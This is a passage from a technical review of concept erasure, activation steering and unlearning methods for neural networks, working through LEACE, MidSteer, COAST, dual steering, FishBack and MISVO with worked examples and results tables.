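*LEACE* (2023) erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. Of two older methods, only one came close to this, and LEACE was about a hundred times faster. A classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also correctly identified women's and men's professions at more similar rates, with the root-mean-square gap across professions falling from 0.198 to 0.084.

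But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it concerns the average woman and the average man, while the gap compares women and men within a profession.

Erasure can even create such gaps. Suppose there are as many nurses as engineers, and women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers. A feature equals 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers, regardless of gender, so women average 0.6 on it and men −0.6. The paper derives a version of LEACE for use when each person's gender label is available. It subtracts each gender's average, which gives female nurses 0.4 and male nurses 1.6. The overall averages for women and men now match, but women and men in the same profession, who had identical values before, differ by 1.2. *Erasing the Wrong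 Thing* (2026) addresses this by imposing the constraint separately within each class of the task, here each profession.

A second set of experiments in *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of a language model. The procedure goes through the layers in order because each erasure changes what the later layers receive. An older method removed 360 dimensions from a single layer of BERT and still left some of the information behind, whereas LEACE removes 17. The table gives each model's prediction error in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older eraser that also guarantees linear guardedness but uses an orthogonal projection.

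| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that these models rely heavily on part-of-speech information, and that SAL would have exaggerated how much. Both conclusions seem right, and the gap between LEACE and SAL is good evidence that the size of the edit matters in practice. Still, Pythia 12B ended up worse than a baseline that predicts words from their frequency alone. A model that had lost only its grammar should do at least that well, so even LEACE's smaller edit probably damaged something else.

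LEACE also made some representations grow until the computation failed. SAL never did this, because it is an orthogonal projection and so cannot lengthen a vector. LEACE can lengthen one. In the worked example, it moves (0.2, 1) to (0.8, 1), which is further from the origin. Blending the two maps just enough to stop the total variance from rising fixed the problem. Any blend still erases the concept, because both maps send Σ_XZ to zero.

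### Steering as a special case

Engineers who steer models often delete a concept with a simpler formula. They take the difference between the average activations with and without the concept and scale it to length 1 to get s. They then remove each activation h's component along s by replacing h with h − (h·s)s. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this deletion is the same as LEACE if the activations are standardised (mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations).

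Real activations are not like that, and neither is the worked example. There s = (1, 0), so deletion is the orthogonal projection, and its mean squared change is 1, compared with 0.36 for LEACE. If x₁ averaged 5 instead of 0, deletion would still set it to 0, for a mean squared change of 26, while LEACE would leave the average at 5 and its change at 0.36. Both methods make the concept linearly unpredictable, so an engineer who only tests for erasure would not notice the difference.

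The paper extends LEACE to replacing one concept with another. LEACE-Switch reverses the sign of the covariance with the concept instead of setting it to zero, and the solution subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts. In the example, this exchanges (1.4, 1) and (0.2, 1), so each point lands where its counterpart with the opposite concept was. The usual steering formula for a switch also doubles its subtraction, which sends (1.4, 1) to (−1.4, 1), far from any of the original points.

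LEACE-Switch always switches concepts in both directions, so if it turns horses into motorcycles, it also turns motorcycles into horses. It also assumes that everything in the data is one or the other. MidSteer has neither restriction. It makes the smallest change after which the representation covaries with "horse" as it originally covaried with "motorcycle". The constraint does not specify what happens to motorcycles, and minimising the change tends to leave their representations where they were.

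Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on the image generator SDXL. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well an image matches the word "motorcycle", and FID measures how much a set of images differs from the unsteered model's images.

| Method | CLIP score, horse prompts | CLIP score, motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycle images | FID, cow images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
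| Usual steering | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, but only MidSteer left motorcycles unchanged. Most of the improvement on cows came from accounting for the covariance of the activations, which LEACE-Switch also does. The pattern was similar for pigs and dogs. Images of legislators have little to do with horses, and the usual steering changed them the least.

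The paper also reports experiments on replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. On prompts likely to draw toxic replies, MidSteer lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281. LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.344 at best, and the usual steering barely lowered it at any strength listed. At the highest strength, the usual steering also cut the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while with MidSteer it was 8.48. When replacing violence with peace in SDXL, MidSteer lowered a violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, but at that setting it also changed the images more than the other two methods did.

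These safety results used MidSteer at three or five times its standard strength, but the proof of minimality applies only at the standard strength. Multiplying the change by five overshoots the target covariance, so the transformation that worked best against toxicity is not the smallest one that meets the stated goal. The experiments support MidSteer's choice of direction more than its choice of distance.

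### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

Suppose a feature equals 2 or −2 when a concept is present and 1 or −1 when it is absent, with both signs equally common. The average is 0 in both cases, so the representation is already linearly guarded. The smallest edit therefore leaves it unchanged, even though the feature's absolute value still determines whether the concept is present.

The theorem has a subtler gap even for linear scores, because it covers convex losses and the error rate is not convex. If a feature takes the values 3, −1, −1 and −1 in one class and −3, 1, 1 and 1 in the other, both averages are again 0. Logistic regression learns nothing from this feature, but guessing the second class when it is positive and the first class when it is negative is right 75% of the time.

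In practice, nonlinear classifiers recover erased concepts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes this objection to LEACE and similar methods, and adds that earlier nonlinear erasers offer only limited guarantees. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests its erasers against nonlinear attackers for the same reason. It also points out that engineers estimate the covariances from a sample, so even linear guardedness holds exactly only on that sample.

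Erasing a concept more thoroughly also removes more of the other information in a representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, and reports that the concept became steadily harder to recover as that number fell. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove a concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost. The trade-off was milder but still present for representations from more capable models, which separate concepts from one another better.

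*LEACE* offers two defences of the linear approach. First, neural networks seem to encode many concepts along linear directions, so linear erasure may remove most of what a model uses. Second, full protection may be out of reach. In the worst case, a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form, and the paper conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. How much the gap between linear and full protection matters depends on what uses the representation. If it is a linear classifier on the last layer, linear guardedness is close to the right condition. If it is another twenty layers of a neural network, those layers could compute the size of a feature, as any nonlinear classifier could, and might recover the concept from it.

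### Useful information that goes with the concept

Erasure can also remove information that is useful for a task. If nurses are mostly women, some of the information that helps to predict "nurse" also helps to predict gender, and LEACE doesn't let a user specify which part to keep. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose SPLINCE, which also requires the representation's covariance with a chosen task label to stay exactly the same after erasure.

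Suppose that in the worked example a task label has covariance 0.5 with x₁ and 0.25 with x₂. LEACE replaces x₁ with 0.8x₂, whose covariance with the label is only 0.2. To keep the covariance at 0.5, SPLINCE has to replace x₁ with 2x₂. This raises the mean squared change, the original distance measure, to 1.8, which is five times LEACE's and larger even than orthogonal projection's. Someone who cares about the task may still prefer SPLINCE's edit.

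SPLINCE helps when later layers are left unchanged, because they receive the task signal at its usual strength. It doesn't recover any information that LEACE lost, since a classifier can get the same information from 0.8x₂ as from 2x₂. It cannot work when the concept and the task covary with the representation in exactly the same direction, because no linear map can both delete and preserve a direction.

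Another response is to settle for partial erasure. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) study what medical models learn from raw records that the experts' chosen features leave out. They remove from the model's representation only what it strongly shares with those features, then test whether the rest still improves predictions. In their toy example, the representation contains four factors. The expert features capture one perfectly, have a correlation of 0.7 with another, and only 0.3 with the other two.

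Complete linear erasure deletes all four factors, because none has zero covariance with the expert features. The paper's method deletes only directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the two strongly shared factors and keeps the two weakly shared ones. Partial erasure suits an audit, where weak correlations do no harm. It would not suit a company with a legal duty to ignore gender, since a linear classifier could still use the correlations below the threshold.

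### Neighbouring concepts in image models

Developers of image generators want to stop their models from producing certain characters, artists' styles or objects. Some of the fastest methods change the weights that process the text prompt, which makes them closer to model editing than to LEACE. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, looks for a matrix W that treats the unwanted concept like a harmless substitute and treats a list of other concepts as the original matrix W₀ did. It minimises the sum of the squared errors on both:

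```
Σ ‖W c − W₀ c*‖² over concepts c to erase  +  Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖² over concepts p to keep
```

where c* is the substitute for c. The formula has an exact solution that takes seconds to compute, but minimising a sum does not keep every term small. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that if a concept to keep overlaps with the erased one by a fraction λ, in a suitably whitened space, it undergoes at least λ times as much change. This is the same ratio that governs how far a ROME edit spills over to similar keys.

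Their own method computes the substitute by projecting the unwanted concept onto a set of safe concepts. It then makes preservation a strict condition, much as AlphaEdit does. They tested it by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checking whether an image classifier still recognised the results.

| Generator and method | Erased object still recognised (before erasure) | Average loss of accuracy on the other nine |
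|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% (85.9%) | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, double projections | 0.8% (85.9%) | 2.4 points |
| FLUX, UCE | 23.9% (90.6%) | 2.2 points |
| FLUX, double projections | 1.0% (90.6%) | 0.6 points |

The averages combine some very different results. Erasing cassette players from Stable Diffusion with UCE lowered accuracy on the other objects by 20.8 points, while erasing English springers did not lower it.

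According to the theorem, double projections should have caused no loss on preserved concepts. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the remaining loss to how Stable Diffusion represents a prompt. The matrix receives each word's vector plus a vector for the word's position, but the condition protects only the word's vector. When they edited an earlier layer in FLUX, before the model adds position vectors, the losses were smaller.

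*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) attributes collateral damage to the choice of erasure direction. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes a character such as Snoopy by deleting the component of the model's internal vectors along the character's own vector. But Snoopy's vector contains much that other cartoon characters share. The paper's method, CARE, computes the second-moment matrix of the vectors for some concepts to keep, adds a small multiple of the identity, and multiplies Snoopy's vector by the inverse of the result. This weighting, which ROME applies to keys, turns the direction of erasure away from what the kept concepts have in common.

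Suppose Snoopy's vector is (1, 1), where the first axis represents cartoon style and the second represents what is specific to Snoopy, and the matrix for the kept concepts is diag(9, 1). The new direction is proportional to (1, 9). Deleting along Snoopy's own vector would move another cartoon at (1, 0) by 0.71, while deleting along the new direction moves it by only 0.11. Deleting along the new direction also moves Snoopy's vector to about (0.88, −0.10), which keeps most of the cartoon style and almost nothing specific to Snoopy.

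In Stable Diffusion, CARE erased Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than AdaVD and changed images of Mickey Mouse less, with an FID of 4.43 against 5.72. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again changed the other characters less than AdaVD did, but it erased Mickey less thoroughly. Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.57 to 22.55 with CARE and to 19.93 with AdaVD.

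## Activation steering divides over what a step costs

Concept erasure deletes a concept, but developers often want to strengthen or weaken a behaviour by degrees. Activation steering lets them do this. To make a model's feedback franker, for example, a developer can take its average activation at one layer on frank examples and subtract its average on flattering ones to get a vector v. The developer then replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv. A larger α should make the feedback franker, a negative α should make it more flattering, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

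This method, additive steering, needs no further training and almost no extra computation. Whether it makes the smallest change that achieves the goal depends on what a step costs. If the goal is to raise the score of a linear probe q by ρ, the step δ must satisfy q·δ = ρ. Any such step consists of a multiple of q plus a part at right angles to q. The part at right angles adds length without raising the score, so the shortest step leaves it out:

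```
δ = ρ q / ‖q‖²
```

Under Euclidean distance, the smallest step that changes the probe's output by ρ is a multiple of the probe direction q. Under a weighted norm with matrix M, the smallest step is δ = ρ M⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q), the same formula as for model weights. This step usually includes a component at right angles to q, because that component can cancel some of the movement the norm penalizes most. The two steps agree only if M leaves the direction of q unchanged.

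The best argument for Euclidean distance is that a developer can limit the worst case by keeping the step short, even without knowing which other directions matter. A step of length 2 can change the score of any other probe of length 1 by at most 2. The other measures all require some knowledge of which directions matter.

### Length and angle

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Some researchers prefer norm-preserving steering, which rotates the activation toward the concept and keeps its length fixed. They argue that direction represents the concept, and that later layers work best on activations of the usual length.

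For example, take the activation (0, 5) and a concept direction (1, 0), and suppose the goal is a cosine of 0.6 between them. Three different changes achieve it:

| Change | New activation | New length | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3.75 along the concept | (3.75, 5) | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Rotate | (3, 4) | 5 | 3.16 |
| Move to the nearest point with that cosine | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 | 3 |

All three new activations point in the same direction, so they differ only in length. Rotation shrinks the second entry, which holds everything unrelated to the concept, from 5 to 4, while addition leaves it at 5.

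Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much an activation's length matters, using seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction detected the concepts almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. This supports the first half of the case for rotation.

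The results gave less support to keeping the activation's length fixed. At a target cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Measures of the steered behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. At high strengths, adding enough of the vector to reach the same cosine also did less damage than strict rotation. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when the concept takes up much of the activation, as in the example, a fixed length leaves less room for other information.

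Rotation is still reasonable for gentle steering, where the lengths barely differ. Length is only part of the explanation, since two methods that both preserved it but rotated individual activations by different amounts had very different perplexities at high strength. The study steered at one layer per model and tried length increases only up to 20%, so the best increase could be larger. Even so, the result counts against straight-line distance for this kind of goal, because the nearest activation at the target angle is shorter than the original, whereas the models worked better with longer ones.

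### Typical activations

Neither length nor angle takes account of which directions a model uses. Nguyen and colleagues start from the effect of a step on other features. If f is the direction of another feature, moving the activation from h to x changes that feature's score by f·(x − h). They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all the other features. Their method, COAST, minimises it while fixing the activation's length and its alignment with the target direction d:

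```
minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to: ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = a
```

Here h and d have length 1, a is the required cosine, and Σ is the second-moment matrix of the feature directions. Since nobody has a full list of a model's features, COAST instead uses the second-moment matrix of activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens of web text. This gives more weight to features that typical text activates often or strongly, though a user could choose other weights.

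In a three-dimensional example, the target direction is the first axis, the activation h is (0, 0.71, 0.71) and the required cosine is 0.6. Rotating h straight toward the target gives (0.6, 0.57, 0.57). If Σ = diag(1, 9, 1), the least damaging choice is about (0.6, 0.67, 0.44), which keeps the second entry closer to its original value by shrinking the third more. The damage outside the target direction falls from 0.20 to 0.085, although the activation moves slightly further. If Σ gave every direction the same weight, COAST would be the same as plain rotation.

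Nguyen and colleagues tested the measure by steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at various strengths, with COAST and with additive steering, and comparing collateral damage with accuracy on six benchmarks. The two had a correlation below −0.9 on every benchmark. But stronger steering tends to increase any measure of distance and to lower accuracy, so the ordinary length of the step might have correlated just as well, a comparison the paper does not report.

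Comparing COAST with plain rotation is a better test of the matrix. In experiments that changed how readily four chat models refused requests, the two methods nearly tied:

| Model | Average accuracy, rotation | Average accuracy, COAST | Difference in steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95% | 65.70% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10% | 60.43% | +2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41% | 71.39% | −0.7 points |
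| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88% | 72.17% | +0.2 points |

COAST had a much clearer advantage over additive steering, with accuracy up to 20% higher at the same steering success. Since plain rotation performed almost as well as COAST, most of that advantage probably came from preserving length.

COAST starts from the rotated activation and improves it by gradient descent. The experiments took only one descent step, which may have left the result close to where it started, so the near-tie doesn't show that the matrix is useless. On school mathematics, COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than rotation on all four models, though the test has only 100 questions. COAST slowed the models by only 1% to 4% compared with no steering.

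### Predictions at the final layer

Typical activations may have large components along a direction that has little effect on what the model writes. Park and colleagues therefore measure a step in the model's final vector λ by how much it changes the model's predictions. Each possible next word y has a vector w_y, and softmax gives the word a probability proportional to exp(w_y·λ).

In one of their examples, a developer wants to steer a model completing "He is my" from male words toward female ones. Ideally, probability would move from "father" to "mother", while the probability of "friend" stayed the same. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let λ = (a, b), and let the scores w_y·λ be −a for "father", a for "mother" and b for "friend". At a = −1.39 and b = −0.29, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15.

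The goal is to make "mother" as likely as "father", which requires a = 0. Additive steering changes a and leaves b unchanged. But this lowers the score of "father", which had most of the probability, and some of that probability moves to "friend". Dual steering, which Park and colleagues propose, also lowers b, to −1.04, which keeps the probability of "friend" at 0.15.

| Method | Father | Mother | Friend | Length of step | KL(original ‖ new) | KL(new ‖ original) |
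|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – | – | – |
| Additive steering | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Dual steering | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Dual steering gives the lowest forward KL divergence that the goal allows, by a longer step. The derivation takes two lines. The gradient of KL(original ‖ new) with respect to the new λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where φ(λ) is the average of the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. At the minimum, this gradient must be a multiple of the probe β, because the constraint only fixes β·λ. Therefore

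```
φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ
```

for some number t. Dual steering adds the probe to the average word vector instead of to λ itself. In the example, the second entry of the average word vector is the probability of "friend", and the second entry of β is zero, so that probability cannot change.

The last column of the table favours additive steering. In this example, it minimises the reverse KL divergence among all predictions that make "father" and "mother" equally likely. Choosing KL divergence therefore isn't enough to decide between the methods, because the two directions of KL favour different ones. The case for the forward direction is a theorem by Park and colleagues about off-target distributions, meaning how the model spreads its probability when each pair such as "father" and "mother" counts as one item. They split the forward divergence into two parts:

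```
total KL = (original probability of the pairs) × (KL for the concept) + (off-target KL)
```

The goal fixes the first part, so minimising the total also minimises the second, off-target part. In the example, the first part is 0.40 for both methods, and the off-target part is 0.04 for additive steering and zero for dual steering. In the reverse direction, the first part depends on the new probability of the pairs, so a method can lower the total by moving probability from the pairs to unrelated words, as additive steering does here.

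The theorem makes two strong assumptions. Every pair must split between its two words in the same ratio, and the probe must determine that ratio exactly, even for vectors unlike those used to train it. Park and colleagues call the second assumption stringent, but they still found an advantage for dual steering when that assumption did not hold.

They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, changing verb endings and switching from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text. When they steered "a photo of one cat" toward dogs, additive steering temporarily ranked an image with both a cat and a dog first. Dual steering moved probability directly from cat images to dog images. It generally preserved the off-target distribution better, though additive steering sometimes did about as well by KL divergence when the total probability of the word pairs stayed nearly constant, so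 unrelated words could gain little.

### Predictions from earlier layers

Developers usually steer at an earlier layer, where the effect of a step on the predictions also depends on the later layers. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the prediction-based measure to these earlier layers. For a small change Δλ in the final vector, the KL divergence is approximately ½ Δλᵀ H Δλ, where H, the Fisher metric of the output, is the covariance of the word vectors under the model's current prediction.

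Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of λ changes when each entry of h changes slightly. A small step δ at the earlier layer changes λ by about Jδ, so substitution gives

```
KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ, where G = Jᵀ H J
```

G is the pullback metric. The final-layer probe β also needs translating. It scores a step at the earlier layer by β·(Jδ), which equals q·δ with q = Jᵀβ. Minimising the approximate KL subject to q·δ = ρ gives the earlier formula again, with G in place of M:

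```
δ = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀ G⁺ q)
```

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse when some directions have no effect on the prediction. Moving in those directions adds nothing to the measured distance, so there is more than one minimal step, and the formula picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

Wang and colleagues found that G is far from Euclidean. In GPT-2 Small, even the closest multiple of the identity matrix differed from G by more than 97% of G's size. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, about three to six of the 4,096 directions accounted for most of the effect on the next word. This helps explain why crude steering vectors often work acceptably, since errors in the other directions hardly affect the prediction.

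The main experiment used sentences from web text and changed the form of a verb, such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method steered until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. The researchers compared the methods' off-target KL divergence at each of these levels. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that the other method's divergence was twice FishBack's in the median case, and the percentage is how often FishBack had the lower divergence. The results for the two larger models cover their early and middle layers.

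| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (additive steering) | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd (additive steering) | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| Three other methods | 1.97–2.67 (80–87%) | 2.20–3.08 (71–78%) | 1.93–3.61 (70–88%) |
| The best of these five in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |
| FishBack with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

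The last row is the most informative because only the metric changes. It suggests that measuring steps by their effect on predictions helps, usually by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.5. The benefit depended on the layer. FishBack showed a significant advantage in only 3 of 36 comparisons about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. G was less uneven at those layers, so a Euclidean step wasted less.

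These results are harder to interpret because the experiments did not apply the formula's step exactly. That step often pointed so far from the probe's direction that reaching the goal would have taken very large steps. The researchers kept its sideways direction but fixed its angle to the probe at 60 degrees in the larger models and about 73 degrees in GPT-2. The step they tested therefore uses information from G, but it is not the minimal step under G.

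The off-target measure also misses probability that moves from the verb pairs to other words, because it compares only the relative probabilities of those other words. In the "father" example, additive steering would get a perfect score, because "friend" is the only word outside the pair. Wang and colleagues defend the measure by saying that the verbs have little of the probability in their test sentences, even though they accepted a sentence only if its three most likely next words were all from the verb pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability. The measure that Park and colleagues used does count probability that moves outside the pairs.

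Each comparison includes only the cases in which both methods reached the goal. ActAdd reached the goal 13% of the time at the earliest GPT-2 layer tested. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of its goals, while the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36%. On the last GPT-2 layer, the Euclidean version reached every goal and FishBack reached 91%.

### Steering toward a reward

Some goals are hard to express as a probe, such as writing code that passes its tests. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use a reward instead, with a penalty for changing the predictions. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u_t to the final activation for each word position t, and maximises

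```
expected reward − λ · ½ Σ u_tᵀ F_t u_t
```

where λ is now the weight of the penalty, and F_t is the Fisher metric at position t, averaged over answers from the original model. The quantity u_tᵀF_tu_t equals the variance of the changes in the words' scores, with each word weighted by its probability. Raising every score by the same amount therefore costs nothing, which is right, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

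For each prompt, the model writes a batch of answers and scores them, and MISVO adjusts the vectors toward those with higher rewards. After 16 or 32 rounds, it returns the best answer found. Entesari and colleagues compared it with AISP, another steering method, and with sampling the same number of answers from the unsteered model and keeping the best. They tested four models on open-ended questions and three on programming. MISVO had the highest average reward in five of the seven cases and tied for the highest in another. On programming, for example, LFM2.5-1.2B passed 73.9% of tests with MISVO, 70.3% with sampling and 67.5% with AISP at its better setting.

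They also compared penalties on LFM2.5-1.2B using 100 open-ended prompts. The KL divergence in this table is summed over all the words in an answer.

| Method | Reward | Length of steering vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
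| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |

The Fisher penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty, with less than a third of the KL divergence. This is encouraging, but the table doesn't show that a Fisher penalty is better than a Euclidean one. The Euclidean penalty kept the vectors to a seventh of the length and changed the predictions far less, so it may have been too strong. A fairer test would adjust the weight of each penalty until the KL divergences matched, then compare rewards.

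The direct KL penalty did worse than its approximation on both reward and KL. Entesari and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they note that estimating the gradient of the exact KL from sampled answers can be very noisy. The exact KL may therefore be harder to minimise, even though it is the more accurate measure. On open-ended questions, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gains there may come from exploiting its errors.

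### Larger steps and whole answers

The quadratic approximation holds only for small steps. In the "father" example, a step computed from the metric at the starting point lowers b by 0.88 for every unit that a rises. Taking the whole step at once would cut the probability of "friend" from 15% to 10%. The forward KL would be 0.41, better than additive steering's 0.44 but worse than the best possible 0.40. Dual steering and FishBack therefore take many small steps and update the metric as they go.

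The direction of a step seems to remain useful at larger step sizes than the estimate of its cost does. In small artificial models, Wang and colleagues took steps hundreds of times larger than the limit within which their theory guarantees a reliable estimate, and the typical step still pointed almost exactly in the best direction.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested whether the Fisher metric could predict, before steering, how much more a Euclidean step would disturb the output than a Fisher step with the same effect. Over 3,515 measurements in 11 models, the median ratio of the Fisher step's measured advantage to its predicted advantage was 0.97. The average ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.86 to 0.76 across three increasing step sizes, so the prediction overstated the advantage more for larger steps but stayed informative.

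This study also goes beyond grammar, which matters because verb endings are unusually easy to test, since they come in neat pairs and a single word is enough to measure success. Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts would add little, because they prove that a Euclidean step never has a lower cost than the optimal step under G. But the proof takes G's definition of cost as given, so it cannot show that this cost captures the side effects people care about in harder cases.

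Picozzi steered two instruction-tuned models toward correct statements about capital cities, less sycophancy and different writing styles. At equal average success, Fisher steps caused 4 to 550 times less off-target divergence than Euclidean steps. These gains are far larger than FishBack's. FishBack's fixed angle and the studies' different goals and step sizes may explain some of the difference. The result is good evidence that the approach extends beyond grammar, but the size of the benefit varies a lot.

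A small KL divergence at each word can add up to a large one over a whole answer. The divergence for an answer is the sum of the divergences at each word, averaged over the text that could come before it. A steering vector that causes a divergence of 0.01 per word therefore causes a divergence of 5 over 500 words. If the steered model starts producing unusual text, where the same vector causes a divergence of 0.1 per word, the total could approach 50. An estimate based on the original model's text would miss this increase.

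Entesari and colleagues prove a bound on this error. For an answer of fixed length, halving all the steering vectors cuts the bound on the error in the penalty's gradient to a quarter. The bound is of little use for large vectors. The KL figures in their table also leave out the effects of drift, because they come from text that the original model generated.

Steering at an earlier layer can also affect the rest of the answer directly, because a transformer uses the activations from earlier positions when it computes later words. FishBack's metric measures only the effect on the next word, so a step in a direction that it scores as zero might still change a word ten places later.

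### Computing the metric

COAST can estimate its matrix once and reuse it, but G changes with every prompt. Computing G exactly for a model with eight billion parameters would take thousands of evaluations per step. FishBack's approximation takes the equivalent of about 340 partial runs of the model for each word it steers, while additive steering takes one vector addition. MISVO generates 256 or 1,024 complete answers for each prompt.

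Picozzi tried an approach that needs less computation. It averages the metric over four reference prompts and computes a single steering vector from four other prompts. Adding this vector on new prompts takes no more computation than ordinary steering. In all 24 settings across four models, the vector moved the average result on eight unseen prompts in the intended direction. It also changed the models' predictions on continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean vector with the same effect.

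That second result covers whole passages instead of single words, but the passages continue the same four prompts used to build the metric, so it is less certain how well the vector preserves behaviour on other prompts. The disturbance on the reference passages was at least twice as large when the metric came only from the prompts used to compute the vector. The choice of prompts to protect therefore matters here much as the choice of sample text does in model editing.

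## Unlearning measures distance from two different models

Model editing, concept erasure and steering all try to stay close to an existing model. In unlearning, that model has learned from data it should not have used, such as a patient's records or a pirated novel, and some of what it does well may come from those data. This is why researchers disagree, as mentioned earlier, about which model to measure distance from. The formal tradition uses a model retrained without the forget set, while most methods for language models use the original.

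### The model that never saw the data

Training is partly random, because it depends on the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same data can produce many different models. The formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. As Yoon and colleagues set them out, a procedure achieves exact unlearning if, for every training set and forget set, the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning allows a gap:

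```
Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ
```

Dist is any chosen distance between distributions and τ is a tolerance, so the full name is (Dist, τ)-approximate unlearning.

The best argument for using a retrained model as the reference point is that it determines how much to forget. If a fact in the forget set also appears in other documents, a model retrained without the forget set still learns it, so the unlearned model should keep it. TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, follows this logic by comparing the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to right answers relative to wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to give the original answer as success. If a retrained model would get 20% of the questions right by guessing, this scoring rates an unlearned model that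 refuses every question and gets 0% above one that matches the retrained model.

Using the retrained model as the reference also accounts for effects that nobody thought to list. In one example, a company trains a model on another developer's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If the model only refused to repeat the copied solutions, it would keep that improvement, whereas retraining without them would remove it unless the other data could produce it too.

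Retraining a large model costs too much, so *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) proposes a substitute. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write 50 questions and answers about invented facts, which no model could have learned. Language models spread their predictions over more words on these than on facts they had memorised, so the predictions had higher entropy. The paper therefore trains models to have high entropy on the forget set. This is a reasonable guess at the retrained model's behaviour if the facts don't appear outside the forget set. If they do, the retrained model's predictions would still have low entropy, and raising the entropy would move the unlearned model away from it.

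Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that perfectly imitating retraining can also harm people who did not ask for deletion, because it can expose their data. Suppose a system publishes the highest salary in a dataset. Someone submits a false salary of a billion pounds and then asks for its deletion. After perfect retraining, the system publishes the highest real salary, which belongs to somebody else.

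### Choosing a distance to the retrained model

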